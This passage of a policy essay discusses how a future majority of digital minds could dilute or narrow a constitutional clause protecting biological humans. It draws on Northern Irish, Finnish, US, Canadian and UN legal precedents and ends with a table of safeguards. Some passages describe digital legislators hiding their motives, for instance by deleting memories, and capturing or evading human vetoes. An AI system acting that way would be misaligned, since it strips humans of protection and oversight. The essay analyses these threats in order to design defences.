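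On 2 November 2001 David Trimble, a unionist, stood for re-election as First Minister alongside Mark Durkan, a nationalist. Most of the Assembly supported them, but unionists voted against them by 30 to 29. One of the 29 supporters was a member of the Women's Coalition, a small cross-community party, who had just changed her designation to unionist. Three members of Alliance, another small cross-community party, then changed their designation to unionist too, and on 6 November a narrow majority of designated unionists voted for the two men, who were elected.

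The members who switched had followed the rules, which the Assembly had relaxed a few days earlier to spare them a 30-day wait. They wanted to save a power-sharing government that voters had approved in a 1998 referendum. Alliance had also long complained that the system gave "others" less influence than unionists and nationalists. Trimble's unionist opponents called the manoeuvre a sham because it was meant to defeat the view of most members elected as unionists. One of them, Peter Robinson, challenged the election in court because it had taken place after the legal deadline. The House of Lords upheld the election by three votes to two in 2002.

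In 2006 the British Parliament tightened the rule so that Assembly members can change designation during a term only if they join a different party or leave their party without joining another. The same law abolished the vote for First Minister and deputy First Minister and let the largest parties nominate them instead. A party can still choose any designation at the start of a term, but its members can no longer switch temporarily to win one vote. This problem was easier to fix than Hungary's because the law could tie a politician's designation to party membership, which is public, whereas an ordinary voter's ethnicity is much harder to check.

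### Comparison with a digital majority

In these disputes, the entrants or their supporters used existing rules that let outsiders in, so they didn't have to repeal a community's protection. Each rule had a respectable purpose, such as keeping ethnicity private in Hungary or giving rejected applicants a fair hearing in Finland. A digital majority could find similar ways around a human-protection clause. An appeals court might admit uploads one at a time because they sincerely identify as human, or a secret ballot might let digital voters choose the "human" representative.

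Jászladány is the closest parallel to the capture of class consent. The law there required a minority's approval, so the majority elected people who would give it. Bosnia has a partial safeguard that Jászladány lacked. Each voter has a single ballot, so anyone who helps choose the Croat member gives up a say over the Bosniak one. This might not deter a digital majority that controlled the rest of the government, because there might be no other seat it minded giving up a say over.

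The largest difference between the Sámi case and a digital one is how fast the entrants' numbers could grow. Finland's 93 entrants could bring relatives onto the roll, but each new generation would take decades. If they had been digital minds whose number doubled every month, they would have numbered almost 12,000 after seven months, twice as many as the whole Sámi electorate. The 2025 law came 14 years after the first disputed rulings. That delay harmed the Sámi, and a similar delay would probably end a human veto.

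The minorities could also appeal to authorities that the local majority did not control. A UN committee pressured Finland, national courts and legislators could overrule a Hungarian town, and the British Parliament could rewrite the Assembly's rules. Humans would have no such authority to appeal to if digital minds formed the majority everywhere and staffed every court. Several independent digital societies might still hold one another to their promises, especially if they traded.

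Finland gives some reason for optimism about majorities. In 2025, its national parliament passed a definition that most Sámi representatives wanted, although the Sámi had far too few votes to force the change. The national parliament gave up little, because the Sámi Parliament still has no veto over national decisions. Digital legislators would give up much more if they returned control of a large fund or a constitutional veto to biological humans.

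## Is admitting uploads and hybrids manipulation or justice?

Some of the people the Finnish court added to the Sámi roll had told the judges they felt Sámi, and many uploads would say just as sincerely that they are human. If the uploads are right, a law admitting them to the protected class corrects an injustice, but the other members could still lose as much as they would under a hostile law.

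### The case for inclusion

Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles for treating digital minds fairly. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist, such as one conceived by parents and one built by engineers. Both principles are mainly meant to stop society from treating digital minds as an inferior caste because they are machines.

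They also think that an accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that a person could survive as one, much as a patient survives a coma. On this view, a woman who uploads is still the citizen she was. If the clause excludes her because she has no biological brain, the majority has narrowed the class by one person. Readmitting her would not dilute the class, because she was already a member.

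In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument that a person could survive the gradual replacement of his brain. He imagines doctors replacing 1% of a man's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Losing 1% doesn't seem to end anybody's life, so the man is the same person after each month as he was before it. After 100 months his brain is entirely silicon, and he is still the same person.

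Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that the man's consciousness would probably not fade along the way. If it did, he would at some stage insist that he saw bright red while experiencing only a dull pink, even though he could reason as well as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.

Critics can answer that many harmless steps sometimes add up to a large loss, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. But gradual replacement is still a problem for anyone who wants a numerical threshold for hybrids. If the clause requires at least half of a person's brain to be biological, this man loses his protection in the 51st month, even though he notices nothing unusual then.

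Derek Parfit thought people care too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. He also argued that a machine could preserve this continuity as well as a brain. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of one brain into different bodies, producing two people who remember the same life. Two people cannot both be the one original, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet having two survivors can hardly be as bad as having none. Parfit concluded that somebody can keep everything that matters in survival even if nobody afterwards is strictly the same person.

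Parfit's account of personal identity is reassuring for uploads but difficult for courts, which assign votes, pensions and houses to particular people. Suppose a woman uploads and her biological body dies. On Parfit's account, the upload is the same person if it is the only one, but not if a technician starts a second copy a minute later. A court that applied this literally would end her membership in the protected class because of something that happened on another computer.

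### The case for restriction

Supporters of a biological class don't have to claim that humans are worth more than uploads. A city that refuses a disabled parking permit to someone who walks easily doesn't imply that this person matters less. A human-protection clause could likewise respond to particular weaknesses, since biological humans would be few, think slowly, need farmland and have no backup copies. Shulman and Bostrom similarly write that most people accept the expense of protecting minorities with costly needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

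Bostrom and Shulman agree that beings of equal moral status may deserve different treatment. A hospital with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to the younger of two patients because she has more to gain. Parents may favour their own children, and people should generally keep their promises. The clause could be such a promise, if humans had given up power in return for it. They also accept that a state may limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if the copies have the same moral status as everyone else, because the limit would make such copying less tempting.

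One test of such a restriction is whether people would accept it for humans in the same position. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably restrict this, for example by making parents post a bond large enough to support each child. A voting limit on anyone who makes copies passes the test because it would apply equally to a human who could copy herself. A rule that excludes an upload who has never made a copy is harder to defend this way.

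Jaynes adds that people who refuse to use computers preserve a way of life that deserves protection and is no worse than a more advanced one. But Jaynes warns that tests of biological humanness could violate people's rights. A strictly biological class might need such tests, since officials could not always recognise a hybrid by sight.

A more serious objection to restriction is that people have often used arguments for favouring their own kind to justify oppression. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Large differences between minds can justify different treatment, but an upload's mind would be very like a human's. Loyalty to one's own community is not a sufficient reason either, because an AI that works in the local hospital may belong to that community more than a human stranger does. Supporters of restriction therefore do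 best to rely on the real differences in how easily uploads can be copied and how little they need.

Some philosophers and scientists reject the assumptions behind inclusion. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, so a perfect brain simulation running on an ordinary computer might have almost none. Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism. On this view, an upload would be a new individual, because a scan copies information but leaves the organism where it was.

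If uploads feel nothing, admitting them to the protected class may take money and votes from humans without benefiting anyone. If Olson is right, an upload could still be conscious and deserve strong rights, but it could not complain of losing its place in the class, because it never had one. Hybrids have a stronger claim under his view, since a stroke patient with an implant is still the same living animal.

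Hybrids are the easier case. A member who receives an implant and stays in the class doesn't make it any larger. But a digital mind might buy a gram of cultured human neurons and claim to be a hybrid. A rule could prevent this by requiring applicants to have started life as biological humans. This rule would treat people differently because of their origin, so its supporters would have to defend it as a practical limit on benefits and say clearly that it implies nothing about moral status.

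### One woman and a thousand copies

Suppose a woman called Ines pays a company to scan her brain without harming it, then runs a thousand copies of the resulting upload. There are now 1,001 beings who remember her childhood and believe they own her house.

If the uploads are conscious, then under the non-discrimination principles they all have the same moral status as Ines, and deleting one would be as serious as killing her. Extending the ban on killing to all of them would place little burden on other members. Deciding who gets her vote and her payment from the human fund is much harder.

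The copies cannot all be Ines, because one can be asleep while another is at work. Olson would say only the woman with the original body is Ines. Chalmers treats such cases as a strong reason to doubt that uploading preserves identity. Most people would say the original person is the one still sitting in the clinic, and it is hard to see how destroying her would turn an upload into her. Chalmers is more confident about gradual replacement, which never produces two candidates. Parfit would say that Ines's relation to each copy is about as good as survival, although none of them is her.

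Shulman and Bostrom also mention that an exact copy might be another instance of the same person. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, since they may have more in common than a woman has with her six-year-old self. Ines and her copies would then share one membership, with one vote and one payment. This seems reasonable at first, but a year later one copy may have become a socialist and another a landlord, and a shared vote would represent neither of them well.

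Sharing could also defeat the purpose of the clause. If the fund pays $1,000 a year, each of the 1,001 would get about a dollar, too little to feed the biological Ines. A thief who stole her scan could impoverish her by running copies of it. A court would therefore have good reason to let her keep her whole membership and protect the copies another way, such as through separate guarantees for uploads.

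The copies would have a better claim if Ines died. If she had moved permanently into a single upload, she would have kept her membership under the survival argument, so one of the thousand copies could ask to inherit it. But that argument supports at most one continuing membership for each original member. The other 999 would need a different argument, perhaps that they are just as vulnerable as she was.

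The difference is large when many people upload. Suppose 100 million of 10 billion humans do what Ines did, for private reasons such as fear of death, and a generous law admits every copy. The class gains 100 billion members, who hold 91% of its votes. A $10 trillion fund now pays each member $91 instead of $1,000. If the same 100 million people had each moved into one upload and made no copies, the class would still have 10 billion members, and each would still receive $1,000.

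Even one-for-one uploading could slowly change who controls the class, because uploads need not age. If each generation started with 10 billion people and a tenth of them uploaded and lived indefinitely, uploads would outnumber biological members in the tenth generation. Humans would have a few centuries to respond.

### How could an observer recognise manipulation?

An observer might first ask who requested the change. A petition from 40,000 dying patients who want to keep their status after uploading looks more sincere than a government bill to admit 30 billion uploads who never applied. But a majority could build minds that sincerely want to join. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect an AI when somebody has engineered the consent, and an engineered request is equally poor evidence that a reform is fair. The lack of a request doesn't prove bad faith either,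 because a paused upload cannot petition anybody.

Shared vulnerability is better evidence, because it shows whether the entrants need what the clause provides. If a cut to the food budget would hurt them as it hurts humans, they have a reason to vote against it. Hybrids would usually pass this test. Uploads would pass it for some protections, such as a right not to be killed, but not for farmland or clean water. A hostile majority could fake vulnerability by designing minds to depend on a tiny payment from the fund, so an observer would also need to know who could change that dependence.

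Resources are easier to check. If a legislature admits uploads and enlarges the fund in proportion, no human's payment falls. The larger fund is good evidence that nobody wanted the humans' money, but it doesn't protect the humans' veto, and the entrants could vote to shrink the fund the following year. A government might also admit uploads sincerely but be too poor to enlarge the fund.

An admission is most suspicious when it reverses the result of a pending vote. If a legislature admits just enough uploads to pass a repeal one month before the ballot, the timing is hard to explain innocently. Anyone can check whether the new members changed the result by recounting without their votes. However, a patient majority could avoid suspicion by admitting the same uploads ten years earlier. A change that reverses a vote can also have a respectable aim, as when Northern Irish politicians switched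 designation to save a power-sharing government.

These signs become less useful once people rely on them. If a court announced that it would look for sudden admissions and unchanged budgets, a careful plotter would admit uploads gradually and raise the budget for a few years.

### Tests of intent

American courts have a method for inferring a government's motives from the Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). The case concerned a Chicago suburb where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black. A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 townhouses there for people on low and moderate incomes. Black people made up 40% of the Chicago-area residents eligible to live in them. The village board voted six to one against rezoning the land.

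The Court held that a racially unequal effect rarely violates the Constitution by itself. The plaintiffs had to prove that discrimination was one of the village's motives, though not necessarily the main one, and they failed. The area around the site had been zoned for single-family houses since 1959, and the justices said the case would have been far different if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of the project. If plaintiffs prove a discriminatory motive, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without it.

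The Court listed several kinds of evidence. Humans challenging an admission law could look for each of them:

- an effect that falls mostly on biological humans;
- earlier laws that weakened the clause;
- suspicious timing, such as a bill introduced the week after humans refused to consent to repeal;
- departures from normal procedure, such as a cancelled public consultation;
- departures from the usual criteria, such as admitting uploads without the identity checks that every other applicant must pass;
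- statements by legislators, minutes and reports.

Direct proof of discriminatory intent is rare. The Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual*, a guide to a law against discrimination in federally funded programmes, notes that most organisations are careful not to make openly discriminatory statements. Digital legislators might be even better at hiding their motives, perhaps by deleting the relevant memories. But Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to inspect an AI's motivations. Intent tests might then work better on digital legislators than on human ones, provided humans could trust the inspectors.

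A harmful law can have an innocent purpose, and good inspection would not solve this larger problem. The Department of Justice manual quotes the rule from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), under which a government discriminates intentionally only if it acted "because of" the harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many public jobs, although more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because the state wanted to help veterans, even though it could foresee the effect on women. By the same reasoning, legislators could pass the test if they admitted 90 billion uploads out of kindness, even if they knew that each human would lose nine tenths of a payment.

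An intent test could also block a fair law. If hostile legislators joined sincere ones in voting to admit 40,000 dying patients to the protected class, a judge might strike down the reform for bad motive even though it hardly affected anyone else.

### Tests of effect

US law on minority voting has tried to avoid these problems by looking at results. Suppose 40% of a city's voters are Black, the whole city elects all five councillors, and white voters always vote against the candidates Black voters prefer. Black voters win no seats, although they could win two if the city were split into five suitable districts. Lawyers call this vote dilution. It differs from admitting uploads to a protected class because nobody has joined the minority, but the voters have a similar complaint, that they can cast ballots but hardly ever win.

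In 1980 the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in such cases to prove intent. Congress responded in 1982 by amending Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to prohibit practices that result in unequal opportunity, although the section expressly gives no group a right to seats in proportion to its population. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes the test the Court adopted in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Plaintiffs had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members tended to vote together, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority's preferred candidates. A judge then considered all the circumstances to decide whether elections were equally open.

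Humans could apply a similar test by comparing what they could block before and after an admission. If humans could prevent repeal last year but the entrants can now outvote them, humans have lost their veto, whatever the legislature intended. The test would detect this loss whether it resulted from a plot that left no evidence or a generous law that went badly wrong.

A test based on voting effects would miss much of the narrowing of the protected class that humans have to fear. Excluding ten thousand hybrids changes no vote among 10 billion people, however malicious the reason. The test could also miss gradual dilution. If the legislature admitted a limited number of uploads each year, a court that examined each year separately might go decades without finding a lost veto. A test that copied *Gingles* closely might also fail to protect humans who disagreed among themselves, because they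 would not vote together.

A court would also need to decide whose loss counts. If the uploads are the same people who belonged to the class before, some of the "lost" votes still belong to original members. Even a real loss is not always unjust. When the Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in 1920, it roughly halved the weight of each man's vote in states where women could not already vote, but men had no right to keep the electorate to themselves. A test of effect can measure how much humans lose when uploads join, but not whether they were entitled to what they lost.

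### What *Louisiana v. Callais* changed

The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) has since brought Section 2 much closer to a test of intent. One of Louisiana's six congressional districts had a Black majority, and a federal judge held that Section 2 probably required a second. The state drew one, and other voters sued. On 29 April the justices ruled 6–3 that Section 2 had not required the second district, so the state had unconstitutionally sorted voters by race.

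Plaintiffs now need evidence that supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. They must offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that achieves all the state's legitimate goals, including any partisan advantage it wants. They must also show racial bloc voting that party loyalty doesn't explain. The majority reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only purposeful discrimination, so Congress cannot enforce it by banning unequal effects alone. It also feared that parties would use racial claims to attack ordinary partisan maps, which federal courts refuse to review.

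A court can still hold a state liable without deciding what its legislators intended. The Supreme Court gave the example of a state whose own criteria produce many possible maps with majority-minority districts, but which rejects all of them without a legitimate reason.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent that a race-based motive is "nearly impossible" to prove and that a state need only say it was seeking partisan advantage, according to the Congressional Research Service. Pamela Karlan argues in Just Security that the ruling reduced the section to a restatement of the constitutional ban on purposeful dilution. She is nearly right, although the rejected-maps example leaves plaintiffs slightly more than that.

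A similar rule would give a digital majority a convenient excuse. Suppose almost all humans support one party and almost all uploads support another. The governing party could say it admitted the uploads to win elections, an ordinary political aim, and humans would struggle to prove that it had acted against them because they were human.

Six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after the decision. The election-law scholar Travis Crum says Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of them, partly because Black turnout was very high in the November elections (Schoenherr, 2026, *WashU Expert*). Crum expects the ruling to matter more after the 2030 census. Wang (2026), in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights*, counts state voting rights acts among the few protections that remain.

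Higher human turnout would add much less time. If uploads doubled in number every month, they would need about three weeks to offset a rise in turnout from 60% to 100%.

Humans also could not rely on the good faith of whoever admitted the uploads. A legislature that admits billions of uploads out of conviction reduces each human's payment and voting power as much as a hostile one would. The uploads will still have their votes after the sincere legislators leave office, and a later government could persuade them to repeal the clause. Safeguards therefore have to limit what an admission can take from existing members, whatever the reason for it. Evidence of a plot could still justify reversing the admission or punishing the people responsible.

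## Which safeguards resist narrowing?

A hostile majority can narrow the class by taking membership away from people or by denying it to their children. The drafters of a human-protection clause could write rules that make both harder, but each rule would leave some methods open. They would need to entrench all the rules along with the clause.

### Permanent membership

The simplest safeguard would read: "Anyone who has been a member of the protected class remains a member for life." The stroke patient with the implant would keep her protection even if a software update shifted more of her planning to the implant, a second stroke left her unconscious, or she missed a renewal deadline.

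Canada once did the opposite. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Background on Indian registration* explains that, from 1876, First Nations people lost their legal status if they earned a university degree, or if they lived abroad for more than five years without the department's permission. When a man lost his status, his wife and children lost theirs too.

Permanent membership mainly delays narrowing. Suppose the class has a stable size and people live for 80 years, so one member in 80 is replaced each year. The majority tightens the rule every year for ten years, each time excluding a tenth of those who would have qualified before. If the new rules apply only to newborns, about 5% of the class will be missing after ten years, compared with 65% if they apply to everybody. But if the last rule then stays in force for another 80 years, the class will still end up 65%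 smaller than it was originally.

The safeguard therefore needs a second sentence that makes any child of a member a member too. According to Indigenous Services Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples (APPA)* (2025), about 327,000 of Canada's 1.12 million registered First Nations people (29%) keep their own status but may be unable to pass it on because of the second-generation cut-off.

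A government could also claim that someone was never a member. Canada's 1985 reform stopped officials from removing eligible people from the register, but officials can still remove anyone they find ineligible. A ministry could reopen the stroke patient's file and announce that her registration was a mistake. The clause could prevent this by barring challenges after, say, five years, although impostors undetected for that long would then keep their membership permanently.

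### No retroactive tests

The stroke patient also needs protection against changes in the law. A suitable rule would be that no test of membership applies to anyone born or admitted before the test was adopted. Without this rule, a government could set a 60% threshold for biological thinking and claim that a woman who had always scored 55% had never qualified.

Canada followed this principle in 1985, when Parliament stopped granting status to women who married First Nations men. Women who had already gained status this way kept it.

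A majority might get round the ban by asking a court for a new interpretation. Judges usually treat such a ruling as explaining what the law has always meant, so it applies to the past too. The ban would therefore have to cover new interpretations and new ways of measuring, such as a switch from counting energy to counting decisions.

A ban on retroactive tests would also make honest corrections harder. Under a strict ban, Finland's 2025 law could have closed the old route onto the Sámi roll but could not have removed anyone who had already used it.

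### A presumption of membership

Another rule would tell officials to treat a person as a member unless the officials can prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. If the threshold for hybrids is 50% and a scan can be wrong by ten percentage points, the minimum in practice is 60% when hybrids must prove their membership, but 40% when the ministry must disprove it.

The presumption would help most when records are missing. Lynn Gehl, an Algonquin woman in Ontario, could not register because nobody knew who her father's father was, and officials required proof that he had been entitled to status. She won in the Ontario Court of Appeal in 2017, about two decades after officials first refused her. Parliament changed the law later that year to let people with an unknown parent or grandparent rely on a wider range of evidence.

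A presumption would also protect many unresponsive patients from a consciousness test, since doctors might never be able to prove that a patient feels nothing. It would help much less against a rule based on an easily proved fact. If a statute defined people with memory implants as not human, the ministry would need only an X-ray to rebut the presumption. The majority could also keep the presumption and quietly lower the standard of proof.

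### Alternative criteria

A definition with several alternatives is harder to tighten than a definition with one. The clause could accept anyone who meets any one of these criteria:

- at least one of their parents was a member;
- a human mother gave birth to them;
- they began life with an almost entirely human genome;
- they grew up from infancy in a human family.

A clone carried by a human mother would qualify under the second criterion, and a child from an artificial womb would usually qualify under the first. A majority that wanted to exclude either would have to tighten several criteria. If it tightened each one enough to reject 20% of people, and the rejections were independent, only 0.16% would fail all four (0.2^4). Among ten billion humans, that is 16 million people, compared with two billion under a single criterion. The real number would be higher because unusual features tend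 to occur together. For example, a child with heavily edited genes is also more likely to come from an artificial womb.

Governments can administer lists like this. For one group of applicants for First Nations status, Indigenous Services Canada's *Addressing inequities in registration due to individual enfranchisement (Nicholas decision)* gives four ways to show a connection to British Columbia, any one of which is enough. One is that a parent, grandparent or earlier ancestor died while living there.

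Canada also shows how a legislature can dismantle such a list. Its first definition of an "Indian", in 1850, had separate routes for people of Indian descent, for spouses, for residents with an Indian parent on either side, and for children adopted in infancy. Laws passed in 1869 and 1876 replaced these routes with either descent through Indian men or marriage to them.

Even an entrenched list would fail if the majority could add a condition that applied to everyone. Applicants for the Sámi roll had to meet one of three tests and also consider themselves Sámi. A similar requirement that members declare themselves human would exclude every unconscious patient, whatever their parents or genes. The clause would therefore have to forbid additional conditions. It would also have to define "human mother" and "human family" without relying on a statute. Otherwise, the majority could weaken all four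 criteria by changing the statutory definition of "human".

### Giving up status

A majority can avoid all of these tests by persuading people to leave the protected class. In Canada this was called enfranchisement, because people who gave up Indian status gained the ordinary rights of citizens. CFJC Today's *B.C. court gives parliament 10-month deadline to make Indian Act comply* reports that Sharon Nicholas's grandfather gave up his status in 1944 so that his children would not have to go to residential schools, the boarding schools Canada used to assimilate Indigenous children. In 1958 all the remaining members of the Michel Callihoo Nation were enfranchised together, and the band ceased to exist.

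The clause could say, "Nobody may give up membership in return for a benefit or to avoid a disadvantage." A court might struggle to apply this, because a government could raise taxes on members or let landlords refuse them, then describe each departure as a free choice. If the rule bound only the state, employers could offer people inducements to leave.

A complete ban on leaving the protected class would be easier to enforce, but some people have good reasons to leave. Indigenous Services Canada says that some adults never agreed to the registration their parents arranged, and that some Métis organisations do not accept people registered under the Indian Act. A bill now before the Canadian Parliament would let them remove their names from the register without affecting their descendants' rights, and apply to return at any time.

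A right to return would protect humans better than a ban on inducements alone. If a woman can take $10,000 to leave the class and rejoin the next morning, whoever paid her gains little. The majority could still pay people to stay away until after an important vote, or make regular payments that stop if they return. But the children of those who leave would still be members, so the majority would have to keep paying in every generation.

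Restoring legal status that people gave up can take generations. Nicholas and others won their case in August 2025. The general remedy took effect on 13 June 2026, 82 years after Nicholas's grandfather gave up his status, and it covered only people with a connection to British Columbia. In November, applicants elsewhere were still waiting for Parliament to act.

### A right to sue and stay protected

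Each excluded person should be able to sue, and should keep every right of membership, including the vote, until the last appeal ends. Relatives and human organisations would need the right to sue on behalf of people who cannot speak.

Suppose a regulation excludes 800 million people from the protected class and the courts can hear ten million cases a year. Hearing every case would take 80 years, so most of these people would keep their protection for life if they could lose it only after a hearing, but would die waiting for a hearing if they lost it immediately. A government that copied digital judges could finish in weeks, so the benefit of keeping protection until a hearing would depend partly on who controlled the courts.

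A legal victory can also come too late to matter. Tiina Sanila-Aikio complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about the 93 people whom a court had added to the Sámi roll, and asked it to tell Finland not to seat the newly elected Sámi Parliament until her case ended. The Committee declined this request. It decided the case in her favour three years later, when most of that parliament's four-year term had passed.

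A legislature can take away protection during appeals by ordinary statute, as Britain recently did. The British government had issued orders stripping two people of citizenship and later withdrew them, but it denied that the two had been citizens while the orders were in force. This affected the citizenship of a child born to one of them during that period. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that a withdrawn order has no effect on whether someone was a citizen.

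The government responded with a bill. The UK Parliament's *Deprivation of Citizenship Orders (Effect during Appeal) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) say the bill stops people who win an appeal from automatically regaining citizenship while the government can still appeal to a higher court. Parliament enacted it on 27 October 2025, eight months after the judgment. The government wanted to keep dangerous people from using the gap between two court decisions, and a digital majority could make the same argument about hybrids.

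Protection during appeals should cover only people who were already members of the protected class. Otherwise billions of uploads could apply, sue when officials refused them, and vote as members while their cases were pending.

### Engel and the meaning of "human"

A majority that cannot change the safeguards may try to relabel the people those safeguards cover. A court can resist this by interpreting a constitutional term independently of how the state's statutes define it. Lawyers call this autonomous interpretation, and *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976) is a leading example.

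The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public trial to anyone facing a "criminal charge". In 1970 and 1971 the Dutch army punished five conscripts for offences such as going absent and publishing a magazine that it thought undermined discipline. Dutch law classed the cases as disciplinary, which would have put them outside the guarantee. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept that this settled the matter, because a state could then escape its fair-trial duties whenever it chose a different label. The court considered three things:

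- how national law classifies the offence, which is only a starting point;
- the nature of the offence, which matters more;
- how severe a penalty the person risks.

Three of the soldiers had risked three or four months in a disciplinary unit, so their charges counted as criminal. One of them received only 12 days of a milder punishment, but the court considered the penalty he had risked. The other two soldiers had risked four days of light arrest and two days of strict arrest respectively, which was too little to make their charges criminal. The first three won on only one fair-trial point, because the army's court had heard their cases in private. The judgment changed little in Dutch law because the Netherlands had already abolished the relevant penalties in 1974, according to a Council of Europe record on Lexploria.

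A constitutional court could treat "human" in much the same way. Suppose a statute says the stroke patient is no longer human because her implant makes 60% of her decisions. The judges would note the statute, but they would also consider what kind of being she is. She has human parents, grows old, needs food and has no backup copy. They would then ask what she stands to lose. If she would lose her income and her vote, they would have strong reason to reject the new label.

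The comparison is weakest on the third criterion. A severe penalty helps make a charge criminal, but a severe loss does not make anyone human, since an upload facing deletion would lose as much as the stroke patient. Judges would do better to use the size of the loss to decide how closely to examine a new definition.

The rulings against the two soldiers also point to a danger. If judges ignored small losses, a majority could take a hybrid's reserved housing one year, her priority for electricity the next and a tenth of her income after that. To prevent this, a court would have to consider the losses together.

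The Strasbourg court compared Dutch law with the laws of other European states, so the Netherlands could not change the standard alone. A human-protection court might lack this advantage, because digital majorities in every country could change the standard together. The doctrine also works "one way only", as the court put it. States may freely call an offence criminal, because this gives the accused more protection. Applied to membership, the same approach would stop a majority from excluding humans but let it admit as many uploads as it liked.

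### Lovelace v. Canada

The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar approach to membership of a minority in *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981). Lovelace was born a Maliseet and grew up on the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick. She lost her Indian status in 1970 when she married a man who had none, although a man who married a woman without status kept his.

Between 1965 and 1978, an average of 1,012 women with status married men who also had it each year, and 510 married men who did not. About a third of these brides therefore lost their status.

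When Lovelace's marriage ended, she returned to the reserve with her children. She had no legal right to live there, and the band council gave registered members priority for housing. Her representatives said she could stay only because supporters had threatened to resist her removal by force.

Canada argued that it needed a definition of "Indian" to protect reserve land, and that 19th-century lawmakers had considered white husbands a greater threat to the land than white wives. It admitted that the rule needed serious reform, but said that First Nations people disagreed about equal rights for women and that it could not act quickly.

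The committee could not rule on Lovelace's loss of status, because it happened before Canada joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1976, so it considered the continuing effects. The Covenant protects people "belonging" to a minority, and the committee did not let the Indian Act decide who belonged. It held that people normally belong if they grew up on a reserve, have kept their ties to the community and want to maintain them. A restriction on where such a person may live needs a reasonable and objective justification and must be consistent with the rest of the Covenant. The committee found that excluding Lovelace was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, so Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her group.

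The committee could not enforce its decision. Canada had told it that ministers were considering letting people lose status only by choice, and that a bill was expected by mid-1981, but Parliament did not pass the reform until 1985, 15 years after Lovelace's marriage. Women's descendants still had weaker rights than men's, and further court cases led to amendments that took effect in 2011, 2017 and 2019. The 2019 amendment finished repairing a rule dating from 1869, although the second-generation cut-off remains. A human who depended on the protected fund for food could not wait 15 years, so keeping protection during a lawsuit may matter as much as winning it.

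### Kitok v. Sweden

Ivan Kitok lost a similar case, although the committee had "grave doubts" about how Sweden had treated him. He was a Sámi whose family had herded reindeer for over a century. Under Swedish law, only members of a Sámi village, an association that manages herding in its area, had the right to herd. Kitok said he had lost his membership under a rule that removed anyone who spent three years in another occupation. His village refused to take him back, and a Swedish court could overrule that decision only for special reasons.

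Sweden said it had to limit the number of herders because the available land could feed about 300,000 reindeer, enough to support at most 2,500 of the country's 15,000 to 20,000 Sámi. Kitok replied that the law divided his people into full Sámi and "half-Sami", and that votes in the villages favoured owners of large herds.

In *Ivan Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), the UN Human Rights Committee turned its reasoning in *Lovelace* into a stricter test, under which excluding an individual must have a reasonable and objective justification and be necessary for the continued viability and welfare of the minority as a whole. The committee worried that Sweden had ignored objective signs of ethnicity and that its rule might be disproportionate. It still found no violation, noting that Kitok could graze his reindeer, hunt and fish, though only by permission.

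Sweden therefore had no duty to change its law. The 1971 act Kitok had challenged was still in force in 2020, when Sweden's Supreme Court held that one village, Girjas, had the sole right to grant hunting and fishing permits in its area. The ruling did not help Sámi who belonged to no village.

Under the *Kitok* test, an exclusion must help the protected group, which would make the test useful in a human-protection clause. Excluding hybrids to save the majority money would fail. But if a fund has a fixed size, every exclusion leaves more for the humans who remain, so the majority could present ten rounds of exclusions as protecting the others. A carefully drafted clause would bar this argument when the majority had caused the shortage, for example by letting the fund fall behind inflation.

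A government could also get round the test by excluding hybrids but continuing to pay them as a favour, much as Kitok was allowed to herd without having a right to. A court might then find the harm too small to condemn, and the government could stop the payments later. Judges should therefore ask what an excluded person can still claim by right.

### Safeguards against each method

Most of these safeguards protect present members better than future ones. The main remaining danger is a descent rule, and the best safeguard against it is to count anyone with at least one member parent as a member. The table assumes that the alternative criteria include this one-parent rule, that permanent membership does not, and that every safeguard is entrenched.

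| Safeguard | Higher threshold | Capacity test | Reversed burden of proof | Periodic renewal | Two-parent descent rule | Paying or pressing people to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent membership | Protects present members | Protects present members | Protects members with records | Blocks it | No help | Stops implants from ending membership |
| No retroactive tests | Protects present members | Protects present members | Protects present members | Protects present members | Protects children already born | No help |
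| Presumption of membership | Helps in borderline cases | Helps when doctors are unsure | Blocks it | Helps people who miss a deadline | Helps when a parent is unknown | Helps when consent is disputed |
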